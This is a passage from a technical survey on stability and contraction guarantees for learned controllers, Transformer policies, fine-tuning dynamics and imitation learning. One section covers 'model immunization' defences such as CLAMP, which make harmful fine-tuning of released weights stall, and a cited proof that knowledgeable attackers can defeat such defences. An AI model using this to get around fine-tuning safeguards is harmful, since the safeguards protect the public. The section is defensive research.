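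The recurrent equilibrium network, or REN, applies the same idea to a whole network. A fixed smooth formula turns any list of numbers θ into weight matrices that make the network contract, so standard training software can optimize θ without constraints. The formula can also impose a chosen Lipschitz constant. RENs include ordinary feedforward networks and stable linear systems as special cases. The "equilibrium" in the name refers to a layer whose neurons feed into one another, so every step requires solving for a mutually consistent set of values. Solving for these values is slow in large models, and the formula makes it hard to include sparse structures such as the convolutions used for images.

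### Nonlinear plants

In *Youla-REN*, Wang and Manchester (2021) combined the two ideas for nonlinear plants and stated that every policy in the search space gives a contracting closed loop. In *React to Surprises*, Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025) later worked out when this holds. Suppose the controller measures the full state and has an exact model, and the base controller makes the loop contract. Then, under mild smoothness conditions, the loop contracts with any contracting Q that has a finite Lipschitz constant. Conversely, any controller that achieves a contracting closed loop with a finite Lipschitz constant has this form.

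Contraction can fail when the surprises come from an observer and unknown disturbances act on a nonlinear plant. Barbara and colleagues give the example

xₜ₊₁ = 0.5|xₜ| + uₜ + wₜ,

here without its reference signal. The observer runs a copy of this equation without w, and Q outputs 2.5 − 5 × surprise whenever that is negative, and zero otherwise. With a constant disturbance of 2, a run that starts with the plant at 0 and the observer at −1 settles at about −1.44. If the plant starts at −1 and the observer at 0, the state instead cycles through about −9.3, 6.3 and −0.9 forever. The cause is the absolute value. In a linear system the observer's error does not depend on the action, but here it does, so Q reacts to the effects of its own output.

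The states remain bounded in this example, and Barbara and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If the base loop and the observer both contract, the distance between two trajectories decays to at most a constant times the largest disturbance. Without disturbances, the distance decays to zero.

*Learning to Boost the Performance of Stable Nonlinear Systems* (Furieri, Galimberti and Ferrari-Trecate, 2024) develops a similar scheme called performance boosting. The plant must already be stable or have a stabilizing base controller, and the network again acts on the difference between the measured and predicted states. The scheme guarantees that a disturbance with finite total energy produces a response with finite total energy, a weaker property than contraction. This guarantee holds for every stable network, and if the plant and any base controller are stable in this sense, the scheme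 covers all controllers that preserve stability.

An engineer who wants to fine-tune an existing policy can use it as the base controller, freeze its weights and train only Q. Barbara and colleagues' guarantees hold only if the existing policy already makes the loop contract, and proving that may require the verification methods described earlier. The guarantees no longer apply if the old weights change too.

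### Errors in the model

An inexact model lets the state leak into the surprises. Suppose the plant above really grows by a factor of 1.3 per step while the controller assumes 1.2. The surprise is then wₜ₋₁ + 0.1xₜ₋₁, and the loop is

xₜ₊₁ = 0.6xₜ + Q(wₜ₋₁ + 0.1xₜ₋₁) + wₜ.

It is stable for every Q with a Lipschitz constant below 4, because 0.6 + 0.1 × 4 = 1. Halving the model error raises the limit to 9, and an exact model removes the limit.

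Furieri and colleagues prove a general version. If the model error has gain δ and the real plant, including any base controller, has gain g, the loop is stable when the gain of the network is below

1 / (δ(g + 1)).

In the example, δ is 0.1 and g is 2.5, so the formula allows a gain of about 2.9, less than the true limit of 4. A REN with a fixed Lipschitz constant can satisfy such a limit for every weight setting. But Furieri and colleagues call finding δ a cumbersome task for general nonlinear systems.

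### What the experiments found

Barbara and colleagues tested a reward that conflicts with stability. It penalized only the size of the control input, so applying no input scores best but leaves the plant unstable. The Youla-REN policy reduced the penalty well below the base controller's and kept the loop stable.

A second test used a two-state linear system whose optimal controller is very close to unstable controllers. Residual policies trained on 100-second runs appeared stable for those 100 seconds, but some diverged in longer tests. The Youla-REN policies came close to the optimal cost and remained stable in the long tests.

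The third test was a linear model of a cart balancing a pole whose mass could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.35 kilograms. The network needed a limit on its Lipschitz constant, which could have reduced performance, but the policy stabilized every pole and performed nearly as well as a classical time-invariant controller designed for the true mass. A residual policy with a standard recurrent network became unstable for light poles. When Barbara and colleagues limited a residual policy strictly enough to guarantee stability, it performed far worse. The extra action affects the measurements much more than it affects the surprises, so a residual network needs a much stricter limit to guarantee stability.

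Furieri and colleagues simulated two vehicles that had to reach their targets without hitting each other or two obstacles. The base controller reached the targets but caused collisions. After training on 100 starting positions, the vehicles avoided collisions. The loop was stable even when training stopped after a quarter of the planned time, and it stayed stable when the vehicles were 10% lighter or heavier than in the model.

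The vehicles were stable but could still break other limits. When Furieri and colleagues marked part of the area as off limits, the trained vehicles violated this limit 67% of the time. Adding a penalty reduced violations to 5%, but it does not guarantee that the vehicles will obey the limit. Limits on the action itself are easier to enforce. *Learning stabilising policies for constrained nonlinear systems* (2025) replaces each extra action with the nearest permitted one. If the permitted set is convex and contains zero, the replacement is never larger than the original, so the extra action stays bounded by the network's output.

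These experiments were all simulations with at most eight state variables. Both groups trained by differentiating through a known simulator, and Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning based on random search. The results show that a controller can have the guarantee and still perform well on small, well-modelled plants.

### Stability from the signs of the weights

Song and colleagues instead divide the tracking error into separate signals, give each signal its own small network, and arrange the signals in a hierarchy so that each converges once those before it have settled. If the plant is stable without the networks, the slope of each network only needs to have the right sign. A network with one hidden unit, w₂·tanh(w₁s), has a slope of w₁w₂ times a positive number, so the slope is negative for any positive w₁ and negative w₂. For large errors the tanh flattens and the slope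 approaches zero, so the signs alone do not guarantee a fixed convergence rate.

The separation into a hierarchy depends on a change of coordinates, and Song and colleagues write that the existence of such a change "needs further study". They argue that a solution should exist because there are 2n² unknowns and only 2(n² − n) equations for n signals. But having more unknowns than equations does not guarantee a solution when the equations are nonlinear. For example, a² + b² = −1 is one equation with two unknowns, and it has no real solution.

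They do give an explicit change of coordinates for the hierarchical case, built from the eigenvectors of the plant's Jacobian. Their theorem assumes that these eigenvectors stop changing after a finite time. In a nonlinear plant, the eigenvectors generally change with the state, so the proof would not cover a robot that keeps moving through different configurations. Recomputing the eigenvectors at every step also limits how fast the controller can run, and the forced hierarchy can exclude the best policy.

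In simulation, Song and colleagues used PPO to train a policy that presses a peg against a surface. A growing share of test runs oscillated or drifted as ordinary training went on, but none did with the sign constraints. On a harder simulated task, in which a robot arm had to open a lid and push an obstacle aside, only the constrained policy learned to reach the goal.

### A Transformer inside the feedback loop

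Large pretrained policies are mostly Transformers, which process a sequence of tokens using attention, where each token takes a weighted average of information from the others. *Stable Transformer-Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control* (Marino, Modugno and Cognetti, 2026) derives a stability condition for a controller that contains a Transformer. The Transformer takes the last 11 measured states and references as input and sets the cost function for a model predictive controller.

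They first require the Transformer to have incremental input-to-state stability, meaning that two runs with different inputs end up apart by no more than a bound set by the input difference. This holds if

(α₂ + F) · N · (α₁ + A) < 1.

Here α₁ and α₂ are fixed numbers between 0 and 1 that scale the connections that bypass each part of the layer. F bounds how much the feedforward part can magnify a difference, N does the same for normalization, and A for attention. The attention term is

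A = ‖W_O‖ · Σ (L / 2√D) · ‖W_V‖ · ‖W_Q‖ · ‖W_K‖,

where the sum runs over the attention heads, L is the number of tokens and D is the width of a head. The W matrices are the attention weights, and each norm is the largest sum of absolute values in any row.

For a Transformer with 1,000 tokens and 32 heads of width 128, L / 2√D is about 44, and multiplying by the 32 heads gives about 1,414. A therefore stays below 1 only if the product of the four norms is below about 0.0007 for each head, and the other factors lower this limit further. Random weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, a common starting point for training, give a product of more than 500.

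Much of this gap comes from a loose step in the proof, which sums the changes in attention scores over all tokens. If no score changes by more than m, the attention weights change by at most m in total, however many tokens there are. Using this fact replaces L/2 with 1 and raises the limit from 0.0007 to about 0.35, which the random weights would still exceed more than a thousandfold. Marino and colleagues avoid the problem by using a small model, with one layer, two heads of width 64 and about 100,000 weights in the Transformer. For that model, even their original bound allows a product of about 0.73.

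A stable Transformer and a stable predictive controller can still destabilize each other, so Marino and colleagues add a small-gain condition:

(1 − ρ)(1 − a) > γ₁γ₂.

The plant under the predictive controller shrinks differences by a factor ρ per step, and the Transformer shrinks them by a factor a, where a is the left side of the earlier condition. The two γ terms measure how strongly each part disturbs the other. For example, with ρ = 0.9 and a = 0.5, the product of the γ terms must be below 0.05. The proof also assumes a known and smooth plant model, bounded states and actions, a long enough planning horizon, and costs that curve upwards strongly enough to outweigh the plant's nonlinearity. Even then, trajectories converge only to within a certain distance of each other.

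Marino and colleagues' controller is not stable for every setting of its weights. They enforce the small-gain condition through a penalty during PPO training, using an approximate metric, so training can end with the condition violated. They do not report the final values of the two sides of the condition.

The result was tested in simulation with strong sensor noise and disturbances, in 10 runs of a drone flying to a target and 15 runs of four robots crossing paths.

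| Network that sets the costs | Drone's final error (m) | Runs with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network | 1.3 ± 1.7 | 50.0% |
| Transformer, no stability penalty | 0.85 ± 0.15 | 37.5% |
| Transformer, penalty on its own stability | 0.22 ± 0.12 | 33.3% |
| Transformer, small-gain penalty | 0.15 ± 0.08 | 0% |

The drone performed clearly better with either stability penalty, but the collision results are less certain. Rates of 37.5% and 50.0% are impossible with 15 runs, so those two figures must be wrong or come from a different number of runs. Zero collisions in 15 runs is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 18%. In open space, the drone's heading error was larger with the penalty, at 0.60 radians compared with 0.25 for the Transformer without one.

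### Transformers that react to surprises

The Youla approach suggests a way to use a Transformer without such tight limits on its weights. Barbara and colleagues note that any contracting model with a finite Lipschitz constant can serve as Q. A Transformer whose input is only the last L surprises is unaffected by older ones, and for bounded inputs its Lipschitz constant is finite, although it may be huge. With an exact model and full state measurement, two trajectories under the same disturbances produce the same surprises after the first step. After L more steps, the Transformer's outputs are identical for both trajectories, and the base controller makes the trajectories converge.

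This argument does not depend on the size of the weights, so it would also cover a large Transformer. Model error is again the obstacle, because the permitted gain shrinks as the error grows, and large Transformers have no useful upper bound on their gain. The approach also needs a state that the controller can measure and predict, which is hard to provide for robot policies that work from camera images. None of the experiments above used a Transformer in this way.

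### Scaling a Transformer's predictions

A Transformer's output can also be corrected as it runs. *LILAD* (Jena, Li and Xie, 2025) uses a model with GPT-2's architecture to predict how a system will move. Given a short series of example states and their successors from an unfamiliar system, the model predicts the successor of any new state without further training. A second Transformer learns a Lyapunov function V.

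If V does not fall by a required factor β from the current state to the predicted one, LILAD multiplies the prediction by a number γ between 0 and 1. Shrinking the prediction to zero would put it at the target, where V is zero, so by continuity some γ gives exactly the required decrease. A simple search finds this γ. This works at every state and for any weights, so the predicted trajectories always converge to the target.

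Jena and colleagues tested LILAD on five systems with 2 to 100 state variables. On the largest, a model of heat spreading over a surface, LILAD's average error was 0.06, compared with 6.35 for the same kind of Transformer without the stability correction. On a small power network, the two had the same average error.

LILAD constrains a model of the plant, not a controller. It assumes that the real system is already stable, and if that is false, its correction makes an unstable system look stable. Suppose the real system is xₜ₊₁ = 1.1xₜ, with V = x² and β = 0.81. LILAD would scale a perfect prediction of 1.1xₜ down to 0.9xₜ. After 20 steps, the predicted state would be 12% of its initial value, while the real state would be almost seven times its initial value.

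The same scaling does not guarantee stability when applied to a policy's actions. LILAD can shrink the next state directly because it outputs that state, whereas a controller outputs an action. If the plant is unstable without control, shrinking the action can leave it too weak to stabilize the plant.

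## Whether the training process itself contracts

If training contracted in the weights, fine-tuning runs from different starting points would all end at the same policy, and one certificate would cover every run. This contraction holds for simple losses but generally fails for large networks.

### Step size and curvature

If two gradient descent runs with step size η are a small displacement δ apart, then one step later they are (I − ηH)δ apart. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss in different directions. Along a direction with curvature c, each step multiplies the displacement by 1 − ηc. If every curvature stays above some positive number, the loss is strongly convex, and gradient descent contracts when η is below 2 divided by the largest curvature.

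For a loss with curvatures 1 and 100, a step size of 0.01 removes any displacement in the steep direction in one step and multiplies a displacement in the shallow direction by 0.99, so halving it takes 69 steps. At a step size of 0.021, just above the limit of 0.02, the factor in the steep direction is 1 − 2.1 = −1.1, so the displacement changes sign and grows by 10% at every step. A flat direction has zero curvature and therefore a factor of 1 at any step size, so displacements along it never shrink.

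### Convexity in a suitable metric

*Beyond Convexity* (Wensing and Slotine, 2018) proves that natural gradient descent contracts if the loss is strongly convex in a suitable metric, even if it is not convex in ordinary distance. Natural gradient descent multiplies the gradient by the inverse of that metric.

Natural gradient descent can contract even on a function that is not convex. One example is the Rosenbrock function, 100(x₁² − x₂)² + (x₁ − 1)², which has a long curved valley and a curvature of −398 along x₁ at the point (0, 1). In the coordinates z₁ = 10(x₁² − x₂) and z₂ = x₁ − 1, it becomes z₁² + z₂², a round bowl. Natural gradient descent in the metric that matches these coordinates is the same as ordinary gradient descent on the bowl, and it contracts at rate 2.

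Gradient descent cannot contract in any metric if the loss has two minima, because a run that starts at one stays there and never approaches a run at the other. For such losses Wensing and Slotine use semi-contraction, in which distances between runs never grow but need not shrink. If gradient descent semi-contracts and at least one run stays bounded, every local minimum is global and the minima form a connected set. Networks with more weights than training examples often have connected minima, but they also tend to have saddle points, where the loss curves downwards in some direction. Saddle points rule out semi-contraction over the whole weight space, though it may still hold in a smaller region that training never leaves.

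Where training does contract, the trained network also performs about as well on new examples as on its training data. Kozachkov, Wensing and Slotine (2022), in *Generalization in Supervised Learning Through Riemannian Contraction*, derive this from the disturbance bound for contracting systems. Replacing one of n training examples changes the average gradient by at most 2ξ/n, where ξ is the largest gradient that any single example can produce. Treating this change as a disturbance, they show that after long training the expected gap between the loss on new data and the training loss is at most

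overshoot factor × 2Lξ / (λn),

where L limits how fast the loss changes with the weights. With L, ξ and the overshoot factor all equal to 1, a contraction rate of 0.1 and 1,000 examples give a gap of at most 0.02.

The proof requires bounded gradients, a metric with bounded eigenvalues, starting weights within a fixed ball, and examples drawn independently from one distribution. A strongly convex loss has unbounded gradients over the whole weight space, so the gradient requirement can hold only in a bounded region. The sampling requirement fails when a robot collects its own data, because the states it visits depend on its policy.

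### Why large networks do not contract

Low-rank fine-tuning creates flat directions by construction. *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning with Controls* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) analyses LoRA, the standard method, in which two thin matrices A and B affect the network only through their product AB. For any invertible matrix G, the factors AG and G⁻¹B give the same product. At rank 16, G contains 256 free numbers, so each adapted weight matrix generally has 256 directions in which A and B can change without affecting the network.

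In the smallest case, a single weight is the product ab and its best value is 1, so the loss is ½(ab − 1)². LoRA normally starts with one factor at zero. Under continuous-time gradient descent, a run starting at (a, b) = (1, 0) ends at about (1.27, 0.79), and a run starting at (2, 0) ends at about (2.06, 0.49). The runs start 1 apart and end 0.84 apart, which is the closest they get. This failure to contract is harmless because ab = 1 at both endpoints, so both runs produce the same policy.

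The example also has a saddle point at (0, 0), with curvatures 1 and −1. Runs that start at (0.001, 0) and (−0.001, 0) end near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), about 1,400 times as far apart as they began. Reducing the step size does not prevent this, because each step multiplies the displacement along a direction with curvature −1 by 1 + η, which exceeds 1 for any positive step size η.

Negative curvature is also normal in large models. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, measured curvature at more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 pretraining runs of language models with 43 million to 787 million weights. They found negative curvature throughout, although after the initial warm-up it was at most about a tenth as large as the largest positive curvature.

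Large positive curvature causes a separate problem. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that when gradient descent uses the whole training set at every step, the largest curvature rises until it is close to 2/η and then stays there. The factor in the direction of largest curvature is then about −1, so small displacements along it neither grow nor shrink. The loss still falls over long periods, although classical theory no longer guarantees it.

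Cai and colleagues extended the idea to training on random batches with adaptive optimizers, which scale the step separately for each weight. Many of their runs were close to the stability limit. At some checkpoints, raising the learning rate by 20% made a local quadratic model of the loss diverge while real training stayed stable. Runs with small batches or sufficiently reduced learning rates stayed below the limit. Since fine-tuning often uses small learning rates, it may stay below the limit more often than pretraining. The loss would still have negative curvature, which Cai and colleagues observed at every setting they tried.

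In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether training runs converge. They copied a network, changed one copy slightly, and trained both on the same batches in the same order. For a small image classifier, changing a single weight at the start of training led the copies to separate low-loss regions, with higher loss on the straight line between their weights. The same change made 0.5% of the way through training had much less effect. The distance between the copies grew during training, but not exponentially.

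Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable under fine-tuning than randomly initialized ones were under training. But more pretraining did not always help. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT on two tasks, the checkpoint with the most pretraining was the least stable, and they found a similar effect in the larger model OLMo. Some of the separated networks also differed in their internal representations, so the runs had learned different functions. Two fine-tuning runs that differ only in their random seed can therefore produce different policies, and each policy needs its own stability check.

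### Pulling the weights back towards the start

An engineer can restore contraction by penalizing the distance from the pretrained weights θ₀. Training then minimizes

L(θ) + (s/2)·‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where s is the strength of the pull. The penalty adds s to the curvature in every direction. If the most negative curvature in a region is −h, the smallest curvature becomes s − h, and continuous-time training contracts there at rate s − h whenever s is greater than h. Flat directions now contract too.

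The penalty also raises the largest curvature from λ to λ + s, so gradient descent needs a step size below 2/(λ + s). Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, derive the same shift for weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero instead of θ₀.

The price is that the weights cannot move far. At θ₀ the penalty has no slope, so only the task gradient pushes the weights away. The pull balances this push within a distance of

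‖∇L(θ₀)‖ / (s − h).

In the example with the product ab, suppose training starts at (1, 0), where the task gradient has length 1. The most negative curvature within a distance of 0.5 is about −1.42, so a pull of strength 3.5 gives a contraction rate of at least 2.08 and keeps training within 0.48 of its start. With this pull, all runs that begin within 0.5 of (1, 0) converge to the same weights, but the product at those weights is about 0.24, and the task requires 1.

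For a large network, the pull might have to be very strong. With plain gradient descent at the edge of stability, the largest curvature is about 2/η. Cancelling a negative curvature a tenth as large would require s = 0.2/η, and the penalty would then remove 20% of the distance from θ₀ at every step. Cai and colleagues cancel the negative curvature of their local quadratic model by adding the same kind of penalty, but they do this only to diagnose stability, not to train the network.

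Kalra and colleagues measured a related trade-off when they trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model further on mixtures of mathematics and general web text. Accuracy on mathematics problems was highest when training left the region where the original pretraining loss stays low, while accuracy on a broad knowledge test was highest when training remained inside it. The mixture that best balanced the two had about 60% general text.

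Reinforcement learning more often penalizes the KL divergence from the original policy than the distance between weights. A KL penalty does not in general restore contraction in weight space, because two sets of weights that define the same policy have the same KL divergence from the original policy. The loss therefore remains flat along directions in weight space that leave the policy unchanged.

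### When the policy changes its own data

In supervised fine-tuning on fixed recordings, the loss function stays the same. In reinforcement learning, a new policy takes the robot to new states, and the next update uses data from those states. An exact policy gradient accounts for this feedback, because it is the slope of the expected reward under the policy's own behaviour. PPO accounts for it only partly, because it reuses each batch of data for several updates.

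Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, analyse repeated retraining when a model affects the data it will learn from next. Let m be the smallest curvature of the loss, which must be positive. Let ε be the distance that the data distribution moves per unit change in the weights, and let β be the largest change in the loss gradient per unit change in a data point. If each round trains to the exact minimum on the latest data, one round multiplies the distance between two sets of weights by at most εβ/m. Repeated retraining therefore converges if

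ε < m/β.

For example, suppose a robot learns one number θ, its estimate of the average force it meets, and pushes harder when the estimate is higher, so that the average force is 2 + εθ. With squared error as the loss, m and β are both 1, and each round of retraining sets the new estimate to 2 + εθ. If ε is 0.5, the estimates are 0, 2, 3, 3.5, approaching 4. If ε is 1.5, they are 0, 2, 5, 9.5 and keep growing, even though every round solves a strongly convex problem exactly.

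Fine-tuning a large policy does not meet the condition in general, because flat directions and negative curvature make m zero or negative. A pull towards the pretrained weights can make m equal to s − h. The condition then becomes s > h + εβ, so the pull (s) has to exceed the negative curvature (h) and the feedback through the data (εβ) combined. Even with a strong pull, the theorem would not directly cover PPO, because PPO stops far short of an exact minimum in each round.

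The value of ε depends on the stability of the closed loop. For the plant xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ + uₜ + wₜ with policy u = −kx and random disturbances wₜ of standard deviation 1, the long-run standard deviation of the state is 1/√(1 − (1.2 − k)²). This standard deviation changes by about 0.8 per unit of k at k = 0.7, about 11 at k = 0.3, and about 350 at k = 0.21. The sensitivity grows without limit as k falls toward 0.2, where the closed loop stops contracting. Repeated retraining is therefore easier to stabilize when the closed loop contracts strongly, and weak contraction can prevent retraining from converging.

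### Making harmful fine-tuning stall

Contraction can also be used to obstruct training. Developers who release a model's weights may want to prevent others from fine-tuning it for harmful purposes. Researchers call this protection model immunization. One approach, from *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025), is to increase the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the harmful loss, because gradient descent tends to be slow when this ratio is high.

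Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* that a high ratio of largest to smallest curvature does not alone guarantee slow training. With curvatures 1 and 100, a step size of 0.01 removes an error in the steep direction in one step. They therefore also make the gradient of the harmful loss small near the released weights.

*Immunizing Models Against Harmful Long-Horizon Fine-Tuning via Contractive Optimization Dynamics* (Sarker, Ibn Abdul Hakim and colleagues, 2026) instead aims to limit an attacker's total progress over any number of steps. Its method, CLAMP, alters the weights before release so that harmful fine-tuning becomes locally contractive and each update is smaller than the last. The following details come from Papernotes' third-party summary of the same title. CLAMP simulates a series of attack steps and estimates the factor q by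 which successive steps shrink. If the latest step has length d, all further steps together cover at most d/(1 − q). For example, if d = 0.01 and q = 0.9, they cover at most 0.1. CLAMP converts this distance into a limit on how much further the harmful loss can fall, and trains the released weights to reduce that limit.

Contraction alone would not hinder an attacker. On a strongly convex harmful loss, it would make the attacker's training converge reliably to the model that minimizes that loss. CLAMP works only if the attacker's updates shrink toward zero while the harmful loss is still high, so it also keeps the starting harmful loss high and increases the curvature along the attacker's path.

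Papernotes reports the following results. Higher numbers mean better protection. The first three rows show how much worse the protected model did on the unwanted task after fine-tuning, as a percentage of the unprotected model's score. The last two show failure rates on the harmful task, also in percent.

| Unwanted task | Best earlier method | CLAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing cars | 3.4 | 26.4 |
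| Recognizing countries from photographs | 9.5 | 15.6 |
| Generating images with Stable Diffusion | 4.6 | 26.7 |
| Harmful text, Mistral 7B | 29.5 | 31.8 |
| Harmful text, Llama 3.2 1B | 25.4 | 26.4 |

When fine-tuning on the car task lasted 50 passes over the data instead of 10, CLAMP's score fell only from 29.4 to 24.5, while the curvature-ratio method's score fell from 7.9 to 1.6. CLAMP resisted this attack for longer, but the attacker still reached about three quarters of the unprotected model's accuracy. On the two language models, CLAMP improved only slightly on the best earlier method.

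The limit on progress also depends on the attacker's choices. CLAMP estimates q for a simulated optimizer, but an attacker who uses a different step size can turn a contracting update into an expanding one, as in the example with curvatures 1 and 100. The estimate compares updates along sampled directions, so it can miss a direction that expands. With a step size of 0.021, a test along the shallow direction would measure a factor of 0.979 and miss the factor of 1.1 in the steep one. CLAMP also needs examples of the harmful task in advance.

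*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that an attacker with enough knowledge can overcome a broad class of defences that slow training. The attacker can restore fast training by enlarging the model, with an overhead that grows linearly with the model's size. It is unclear whether CLAMP belongs to this class, since it tries to limit total progress as well as speed.

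### Perfect convergence to an unstable loop

With the policy u = −kx, the earlier plant dx/dt = x + u has the closed loop dx/dt = (1 − k)x, which contracts only if k is above 1. The pretrained policy has k = 3. An engineer fine-tunes it on recordings of an expert who controlled an easier plant, dx/dt = 0.2x + u, with u = −0.5x. The expert's loop contracted at rate 0.3.

If the recorded states have an average square of 1, the squared-error loss is ½(k − 0.5)². Its curvature is 1 everywhere, so each training step of size 0.1 multiplies the distance between any two runs by 0.9. After 100 steps, k is within 0.0001 of 0.5, and the policy reproduces the expert's actions almost exactly. But k falls below 1 at step 16, and from then on the closed loop is unstable. The final loop is dx/dt = 0.5x, so any error doubles about every 1.4 units of time.

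With a pull of strength s towards k = 3, training would end at (0.5 + 3s)/(1 + s), which is above 1 only if s is greater than 0.25. Training already contracts without the pull, so the curvature of the loss does not show that one is needed. The 0.25 threshold depends on the plant, which does not appear in the loss.

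## How small imitation errors grow in a stable system

The policy in the last example failed because its expert had controlled an easier plant. Supervised fine-tuning can also fail when the expert demonstrates on the same plant the policy will control, even if that plant is stable. Behaviour cloning reduces the action error only in the states the expert visited. When the policy runs on its own, small errors take the plant to slightly different states, where the policy may make larger errors. Researchers call this compounding error. Over a run of H steps, the total error exceeds the action error on the expert's states by a factor that grows with H.

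### Tokens and continuous actions

Imitation errors compound mildly for policies that choose from a finite list, such as language models choosing tokens. Suppose a policy departs from the expert's choice with probability p in each state the expert visits, and the loss at each step is at most 1. The probability of any departure within H steps is at most Hp, and a departure adds at most H to the total loss, so the expected added loss is at most H²p. With H = 100 and p = 0.00001, this bound is 0.1. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell gave an argument of this kind in 2010.

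The argument fails for continuous actions, because a policy almost never outputs exactly the expert's action. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) considers learning an unknown curve with slope at most 1 from n exact points. The error can fall to about 1/n, but the probability of missing the exact value at a new point stays at 1. With p = 1, the bound H²p is useless. A useful bound must instead account for how much the plant and the policy together magnify small errors.

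Simchowitz and colleagues measure this with a strong form of incremental input-to-state stability. Two runs with states x and x′ and inputs u and u′ must satisfy

‖xₜ₊₁ − x′ₜ₊₁‖ ≤ C·ρᵗ·‖x₁ − x′₁‖ + Σ C·ρᵗ⁻ᵏ·‖uₖ − u′ₖ‖,

where ρ is below 1 and the sum runs over the steps k up to t. With equal inputs, this is contraction in discrete time. If the plant under the learned policy has this property, the total extra cost is at most C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times the total action error on the expert's states, where L is the policy's Lipschitz constant. For C = 2, ρ = 0.8 and L = 1, the factor is 30 for a run of any length. So errors do not compound if the learned loop contracts, but behaviour cloning doesn't ensure that it does.

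### An exponential lower bound

The central result of Simchowitz and colleagues is that errors can compound exponentially even when the plant is stable in this sense both by itself and under the expert. They construct a family of tasks in which an algorithm can reduce the action error on the expert's states to about ε. Yet for every algorithm that outputs a "simple" policy, at least one task in the family has an expected extra cost of the order of

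min(1.05ᴴ·ε, 1/(M·L²)).

A policy is simple if it depends only on the current state, its average action is a smooth function of that state, and any noise it adds has the same distribution in every state. L and M limit the slope and curvature of the average action. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 when H is 100 steps and 17,000 when H is 200. More demonstrations reduce ε, but if doubling them halves ε, the expert must supply twice as many for every 14 extra steps to offset this growth.

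The core of the proof is a pair of plants with two state variables, y and z, and two inputs, u and v. With one parameter set to 1/4, each step changes the state as follows:

- Plant 1: y becomes 1.25y + 0.375z + u, and z becomes −0.375y + 0.5z + v.
- Plant 2: y becomes −0.9375y + 0.375z + u, and z becomes 0.5z + v.

Both plants are stable without control. Each has its own expert, which sets y to zero in one step and halves z. If a demonstration starts with y = 0, then y stays at zero, and both experts apply u = −0.375z and v = 0. These recordings are identical for the two plants and do not show how to respond when y is not zero.

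An imitator that matches these recordings applies u = ay − 0.375z for some number a. Each step then multiplies y by 1.25 + a in plant 1 and by −0.9375 + a in plant 2. Stability requires both factors to lie between −1 and 1, but they are 2.1875 apart, so no value of a stabilizes both plants. Even the best choice of a lets y grow by 9.4% per step. Copying the expert causes this instability. In plant 1, an error in y changes z, which would then pull y back, but the copied term −0.375z cancels that pull.

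An imitator could learn these linear rules exactly, so the full construction adds a distant region where the expert's actions follow a complicated curve. Small errors in copying that curve make y slightly nonzero one step later. An error of 0.001 that grows 9.4% per step reaches 1 after 78 steps. The instability here begins right next to the data, whereas in the earlier example of a policy that was right on its data and unstable elsewhere, ordinary runs never reached the dangerous states.

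The proof assumes that the algorithm does not know the plant and cannot try out actions or ask the expert for more demonstrations. It also assumes that the data are narrow and the policy is simple. The proof depends on all of these assumptions. The bound holds however the algorithm uses the recordings, so it also covers reinforcement learning from recorded data.

A policy that is not simple can sometimes avoid this error growth. Suppose each step multiplies the state x by a fixed factor, either 1.2 or −1.2, and then adds the action, but the policy does not know which factor applies. It can alternate between the actions −1.2x and 1.2x. The wrong action multiplies the size of the state by 2.4, but the right one then sets it to zero. If the plant may be unstable without control, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a worse bound, with a factor of 2ᴴ, that applies to every kind of policy. The system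 used in their proof needs more state variables for longer runs, at least 43 for 100 steps.

They also simulated a four-variable version of plant 1 and trained each policy on 8,192 demonstrations. As training went on, error on held-out expert data fell while error in actual runs rose. Random actions caused larger errors at first, but these did not accumulate, and over runs of up to 32 steps random actions did better than every learned policy. Diffusion policies did better than ordinary behaviour cloning, and better still when they executed several actions at a time.

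### Remedies and the plants they need

Several methods avoid exponential error growth by removing one of these premises. The table compares the total error over a run with the total action error on the training states, ignoring constant factors.

| Remedy | Growth with run length H | Must the plant be stable without feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| Known plant, stabilizing policies only | None | No |
| Spread-out expert data | Proportional to H | No |
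| Matching the expert's derivatives | None | No |
| Noise added to the expert's actions | Proportional to H | No |
| Executing actions in chunks | None | Yes |
| Rounding actions to bins | At most proportional to H | Yes |
| Rounding actions and learning a plant model | None | Yes |

An engineer who knows the plant can restrict training to policies that stabilize it, as the certification methods in earlier sections do. The bound with the factor of 30 then applies. Finding such a policy may take a lot of computation, and an error in the plant model can bring the problem back.

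Ordinary behaviour cloning is enough if the expert's data are spread out. Simchowitz and colleagues require the expert's states to have a probability density that changes gradually across a region containing almost all of them. For d state variables, the total error is then at most of the order of

H·d²·C²/(1 − ρ)² · (action error + √q),

where q is the probability that a state lies outside that region or near its edge, and C and ρ describe the plant under the expert. Good experts tend to produce the opposite kind of data. If the expert's loop halves every difference at each step, ten steps reduce the spread of the starting states to a thousandth. The faster the expert's loop contracts, the less its recordings contain about how to recover from an error.

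### Learning how the expert would respond

In 2022 Daniel Pfrommer and colleagues proposed Taylor series imitation learning, which trains the policy to match both the expert's actions and their derivatives, meaning how those actions would change if the state were slightly different. The lemma behind the method, as Simchowitz and colleagues restate it, is that if the policy's action error is at most (1 − ρ)r/C at every state within a distance r of the expert's trajectory, the policy's own trajectory stays within r of the expert's. This is the discrete-time version of the tube around a contracting system.

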